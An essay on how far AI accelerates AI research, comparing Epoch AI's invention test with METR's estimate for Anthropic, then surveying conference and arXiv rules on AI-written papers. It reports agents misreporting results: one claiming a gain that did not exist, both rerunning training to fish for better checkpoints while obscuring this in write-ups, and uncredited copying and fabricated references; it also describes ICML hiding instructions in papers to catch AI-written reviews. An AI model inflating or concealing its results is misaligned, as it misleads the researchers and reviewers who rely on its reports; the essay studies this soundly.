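AI companies measure progress by how capable their models are. One common unit is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute from an older model to a newer one as the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model without changing their algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute went up fourfold.

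Better algorithms come from research labor and from computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI made research labor ten times as productive and the company had no extra computing power for experiments, software progress would speed up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Researchers would have many more ideas than they could test.

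Finished papers don't appear in this formula. Writing one is a small part of research labor, and a company can use a better training method without publishing it. AI can also increase the labor term without completing any project. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate their field.

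AI can therefore speed up research by assisting people, even if it can't complete papers on its own. A much larger speed-up comes closer to requiring that ability, because if people still have to choose every question and judge every result, their time will eventually limit progress, however fast the coding gets. An agent that could reliably finish an open-ended project alone would remove that limit, although computing power for experiments would still limit progress.

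### Epoch AI's test of invention

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Owen (2026) reports the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarize them in an article of the same title.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. A language model that learns to code by trial and error usually gets only one number per attempt, such as pass or fail, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses the error messages. The model in effect teaches itself, because it can judge each part of its attempt better once it has the feedback.

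GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen this paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and the task of inventing a training method that would beat a strong existing baseline, with no internet access. The measure was the share of SDPO's gain that they achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the agent reported that it did.

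Both agents reran nearly identical training runs to get better scores. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten reruns will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The agents reasoned in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. A reviewer who saw only the manuscript would have had trouble noticing any of this, which is another reason to doubt that review scores measure research ability.

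Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but didn't credit SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text, so knowing the idea evidently wasn't enough to reproduce the result. Fable 5.1's failure may have had as much to do with judgment as with coding, since an agent has to decide whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a bug.

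The test has used only one human method so far, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions would also fail to invent something as good, so the 15% figure doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. It does show that these models couldn't yet reliably make such an advance alone.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment that suggests a different conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though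 they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the details:

| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
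| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR warned that tuning to benchmarks, or Anthropic's slow progress in the earlier period, could have inflated the higher figure.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

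METR's estimate also covers only tasks with checkable answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it may not apply to more complex real-world work. Some headlines suggested a broader result, such as AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Still, a likely doubling found by an evaluator with this much access is stronger evidence of acceleration than any collection of generated papers.

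### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things.

| | Epoch AI's test | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | One agent working alone | Anthropic's staff, with AI help |
| Work covered | Inventing one training method | Everything that improved the company's models |
| Measure | Share of a human method's gain | Growth in capability over time |
| Models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in the main test | Anthropic's released and unreleased models |

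Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her time writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and the other 40% choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the first kind of work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the second, each project takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of the original time. She finishes 2.2 times as many projects, although the AI couldn't have completed any of them alone. She also discards the AI's bad results before they do any harm, which nobody did for the agents in Epoch AI's test.

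Many useful tasks also have a score. The weak-to-strong agents beat human researchers on one such task, and developers can use a small gain in training speed or data quality directly in the next model. This explanation fits METR's own finding that AI systems hadn't yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently.

How much AI must be helping researchers depends on the model of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, notes that better algorithms are only one source of effective compute. If algorithms and computing power had each supplied half of its growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement with labor alone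 takes 3², or nine, times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

Tadepalli objects that a company would have good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. If Anthropic had quadrupled both labor and experiment compute, software progress would be four times as fast, but labor alone would account for a factor of only 4^0.55, or 2.1. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%, not 80%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, which is about the compute used to test ideas. His estimate depends on an assumption about how Anthropic responded, so the share remains uncertain. On either estimate, AI contributed a good deal without being able to do open-ended research on its own.

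### Better evidence for forecasts

Paper counts are a poor basis for forecasting AI progress, since a system such as FARS can produce many weak papers. Lines of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. His models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, but only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

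The most direct way to find out how much AI helps people is an experiment in which they do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) has done this with open-source software developers. In early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI. In a later study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks that selection effects kept out of the experiment. A similar trial with AI researchers would have to pay them enough to work without AI, and should measure how long they take to reach a result that holds up.

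Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI also argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence on how far AI could speed up AI progress. One useful experiment would be to give similar teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much their output changes. This would help settle the disagreement between Cotra and Tadepalli, which depends on how well extra labor can make up for scarce computing power.

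Forecasting when agents can work alone would require separate measurements. Epoch AI plans to repeat its invention test, and the share of a human method's gain that agents achieve at a fixed cost would be a useful trend to track. Each round needs a method that the models haven't seen, since newer models had apparently memorized SDPO before Epoch AI finished its write-up. More shadow evaluations would also help, especially if a human team answered the same questions under the same deadline.

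Tracking individual research tasks would also help. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated how far current systems automate each, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but a forecaster could use them to track whether automation of choosing research directions lags behind automation of coding. Benchmark scores alone can miss such gaps. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

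## Authorship, disclosure and publication rules

Research agents can affect scientific publishing even if they don't speed up AI research, because even weak papers have to be reviewed. Every paper also needs an author, partly to receive credit and partly to answer for its claims. If a reader discovers that the student's test photographs were also in her training set, the student can explain the mistake, correct or retract the paper, and accept the damage to her reputation. A language model could draft the correction, but it has no reputation to lose and would not be affected by suspension from a conference.

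Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires all authors to be real people because authors must be able to take responsibility for their work. NeurIPS (2026) bars agents and language models from authorship for the same reason, and ICML also bars language models as authors.

Human authors can't always vouch for everything in a paper either. Some physics papers have thousands of authors, few of whom could check the whole analysis. According to CERN Courier (2026), the preprint server arXiv would leave the research collaboration to find and punish the member responsible for a bad submission, rather than suspend every author. Authorship therefore requires people who can be held to account, even if each of them did or checked only part of the work.

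### The rules at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and arXiv

All four venues accept papers that people wrote with AI, except in one NeurIPS track, and all hold the human authors responsible for the result. They differ on disclosure and penalties. A desk rejection is a rejection without full review.

| Venue and edition | AI-written text | Disclosure | Fabricated references | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
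| ICLR 2027 (papers due September 16, 2026) | Allowed | Mandatory section in every paper | An ethics violation if they amount to a substantial falsehood | Desk rejection |
| ICML 2026 (call revised December 12, 2025) | Allowed as help with writing or research | Encouraged for notable uses in the research | Authors are fully responsible for all content | Desk rejection and other sanctions |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track (handbook version 2026.3) | Allowed | Expected if AI is an important or unusual part of the method | A violation of the Code of Conduct | For ethics violations, up to loss of publication and a report to the author's institution |
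| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Only copyediting and similar changes | Required at submission | Not the subject of the track's AI rule | Desk rejection |
| arXiv (clarified in May 2026) | Allowed if the authors check it | The penalty doesn't depend on it | Evidence that nobody checked the text | One-year suspension |

ICML had not yet posted its 2027 call in late November 2026, so its 2026 rules are the latest.

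ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* has the most detailed disclosure rules. It requires authors to disclose AI's help with hypotheses, experimental design, implementing methods, proofs and interpreting results, among other tasks. It only recommends disclosure for drafting text, editing, finding literature and writing code. This is looser than ICLR's 2026 policy, which required authors to disclose any use of a language model.

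Some of the new categories overlap. If a model writes the script that trains the student's networks, it is creating code, which she doesn't have to disclose, but arguably also implementing a method, which she must. Disclosure is required for using a model to "propose or refine hypotheses" but only recommended for "brainstorming", though a single conversation could easily include both.

arXiv has the most specific penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that it applies when there is incontrovertible evidence that the authors didn't check a model's output. His reasoning, in a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026), is that "we can't trust anything in the paper" after that. Examples of such evidence include citations of nonexistent papers and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A detection program and complaints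 from readers help arXiv find these papers. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, but some will first have to submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere. CERN Courier reports that three such submissions are typically enough to lift the restriction.

### A grammar edit, a drafted section and a complete paper

Suppose the student submits her calibration study under her own name. A model may have corrected her grammar, a writing tool may have drafted her literature section, or a research agent may have written the entire paper.

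| | Grammar edit | Drafted literature section | Complete paper by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Allowed, disclosure recommended | Allowed, disclosure recommended | No stated limit on AI's share, but she must disclose most of the research tasks |
| ICML 2026 | Allowed | The call allows AI help, but another rule casts doubt on it | Unclear whether she qualifies as an author |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Allowed without disclosure | Allowed, but the need for disclosure is unclear | No clear minimum for her own contribution |
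| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Allowed with disclosure | Barred | Barred |
| arXiv | Allowed | Allowed if she checks it | Allowed if she checks it |

Even the strictest of these rules permits the grammar edit. At ICLR she would need the mandatory section anyway, so mentioning the edit would add only one sentence.

The literature section is riskier because of its references. One nonexistent paper could get her a desk rejection from ICLR or a year's suspension from arXiv. She is also responsible if she cites a real paper that doesn't support her sentence, but that would be much harder for either of them to detect. ICML's call for papers allows AI tools to assist with writing, but its *Peer-review Ethics* requires that the paper be "entirely written by the authors." Presumably ICML meant this requirement to prevent plagiarism, but read literally it would rule out a section that a tool drafted.

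The largest gap in the rules appears when an agent produces the complete paper. ICML's ethics rules define the authors as exactly the individuals who made a significant contribution to the research. If the agent chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the text, the student may not meet that definition, and the agent isn't eligible, so a strict reading could leave the paper with no possible author. ICLR and NeurIPS put more weight on responsibility, which the student can accept without having done the work. But ICLR's sample disclosure includes the sentence "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", and none of these rules defines an adequate review, so the student could use the same sentence after spending ten minutes on the abstract or two days on the code.

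Yamada and colleagues withdrew The AI Scientist's workshop paper because clear standards for disclosure and evaluation were lacking. ICLR's 2027 policy provides much of what was missing on disclosure but hardly anything on evaluation.

### What one false reference reveals

Fabricated references have already appeared in published work. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled blog post about papers from NeurIPS 2025, objects to the idea that such references don't necessarily affect a paper's validity. It argues that this idea tempts authors to see how much responsibility they can hand to models.

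Both sides have a point. An invented citation in the related-work section doesn't change the result of an experiment, but it is good evidence that nobody read the reference list. Suppose that 10% of authors are careless, and that a fabricated reference appears in 20% of their papers but in only 0.5% of careful authors' papers. After finding one, a reader should think that the author is careless with probability

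(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 0.82

or 82%, up from 10%. A clean list lowers the probability only to about 8%. arXiv's inference from a false reference to an unchecked paper is therefore reasonable, but the absence of false references is hardly reassuring.

arXiv's check for signs that nobody read a paper before submission, such as fabricated references, will become less reassuring as agents improve. The agents in the ResearchArena tests often fabricated references, but ScientistTwo's papers contained none after automatic repair. A person could submit a paper from a system like ScientistTwo without reading it and leave none of these signs.

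Research integrity experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that anyone can enforce the arXiv policy at scale. Even the simplest check, whether a paper's references exist, took ICLR a lot of work in 2026. A program extracted each submission's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It often flagged references to real papers, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then program chairs therefore checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at every flagged submission. ICLR desk-rejected submissions with confirmed false references but allowed appeals. It desk-rejected 779 papers in all but hasn't published how many had false references, so 779 is an upper limit.

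### Measured pressure on peer review

Submissions to ICLR rose by 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, by ICLR's official count. The number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. Submissions per reviewer therefore rose from 0.63 to 0.90, and each paper needs several reviews.

These figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI. ICLR notes that machine learning was growing quickly before AI tools could do much of the research. It also found that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who was reviewing for the conference. A quarter of these papers were desk-rejected, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Some clearly contained low-quality AI text, but others were excellent. Inexperienced authors would probably do worse than average even without AI.

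The two sets of ICLR figures don't match exactly. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections that ICLR reports for the whole conference. The first set may be heavily rounded, or may include submissions that ICLR left out of its official total.

Text detectors give more direct evidence of AI use, though only in the writing. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track's chairs ran a detector called Pangram on their submissions. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 75% that the text includes AI writing. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. NeurIPS compared scores across two years and two tracks.

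| Submissions | Papers | At least 50% of windows flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations, 2025 (sample) | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Datasets and evaluations, 2026 (sample) | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |

The increase is too large to dismiss as noise. However, a flagged window may contain a lot of human text, and the last figure for the 2026 position papers fell from 42.7% to 12.7% with windows of about 100 words. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers that another conference accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none had half its windows flagged. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 2%, or about 18 papers in a track this size, though audits of Pangram put the rate below 0.1%.

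The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, based on the shorter windows, stricter thresholds and other evidence, such as authors' declarations. They asked for proof that another 123 papers complied with the rules. Twenty-two of the rejected papers had at least half their windows flagged although their authors had declared no AI use or omitted the declaration, so self-reporting evidently misses some cases.

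Reviewers use AI too, which makes it harder for conferences to cope with the extra papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a detector's estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. ICML checked for AI use without such an estimate by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a model asked to write a review would include telltale phrases. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken its AI rules when reviewing other people's work, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Other reviewers probably broke the rules without being caught.

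### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers, reversed the usual authorship rule by requiring an AI system as first author. Its 19% acceptance rate was lower than ICLR's that year, although papers at the two conferences faced very different competition.

Listing an AI system as first author doesn't show how much of the work it did. For example, people helped edit Trehan and Chopra's accepted paper on jailbreak detection. The conference gave the AI system more of the credit, but people remained largely responsible for the paper and would have to decide whether to correct an error if a reader found one.

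The idea has since spread to at least one larger venue, through the NeurIPS workshop track for AI-led papers.

### Separate venues, run records or one standard

Separate venues for machine-written papers keep them away from reviewers who never agreed to check such work. The NeurIPS position-paper chairs argue that authors who submit AI-generated text shift the work of verifying it to reviewers. Organizers of a separate venue can also require more than an ordinary conference does, such as a full account of what people did. But separate venues depend on authors identifying their papers honestly, and authors have an incentive to hide AI use if disclosing it would send their paper to a less prestigious venue instead of ICLR.

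Mandatory run records would make nondisclosure harder. The NeurIPS chairs asked authors under suspicion for an online document with its version history, marking the last version before AI edits, the version just after them and the final one. They expect such audit trails to become standard. These trails can show who wrote the text, but not whether the experiments were sound. Fujimura's records are better suited to checking the experiments because they include all human input, plans saved before the experiments began, and a single command that regenerates the reported numbers. Luo and colleagues showed that records of this kind also make faults easier to find.

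Reading these records for an hour per submission would have taken ICLR nearly 20,000 hours in 2026, so a conference could realistically check only a random sample or the papers it was about to accept. An author could also edit a record before submitting it, unless an outside service had stored the original.

The case for holding AI-written and human-written papers to the same standard is that a leaked test set ruins an experiment whether a person or an AI made the mistake. ICML already tells reviewers to judge submissions only by their contents. A single standard also avoids deciding how much AI use makes a paper "AI-written", which is increasingly hard when most papers involve some. Kong and colleagues similarly regard AI use in research as a problem of disclosure and responsibility more than of detection.

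Holding all papers to one standard doesn't limit how many are submitted, but submission limits can also apply to everyone. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one of those can be a paper on which no author has published at a major venue. A first-time author with a system like FARS would have to choose one of its many papers. This second limit gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to an established researcher who did none of the work. ICLR also publishes every submission with its authors' names after the decisions, including the rejected ones, so anyone who submits a careless paper is eventually identified.

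The best rules would probably hold all papers to the same scientific standard, limit the number of submissions, and require code and results from every experimental paper, with fuller records when an agent did most of the research. If the agent ran the experiments unattended, those records may be the only way for reviewers to find out what happened, because there is no person who ran them to ask.
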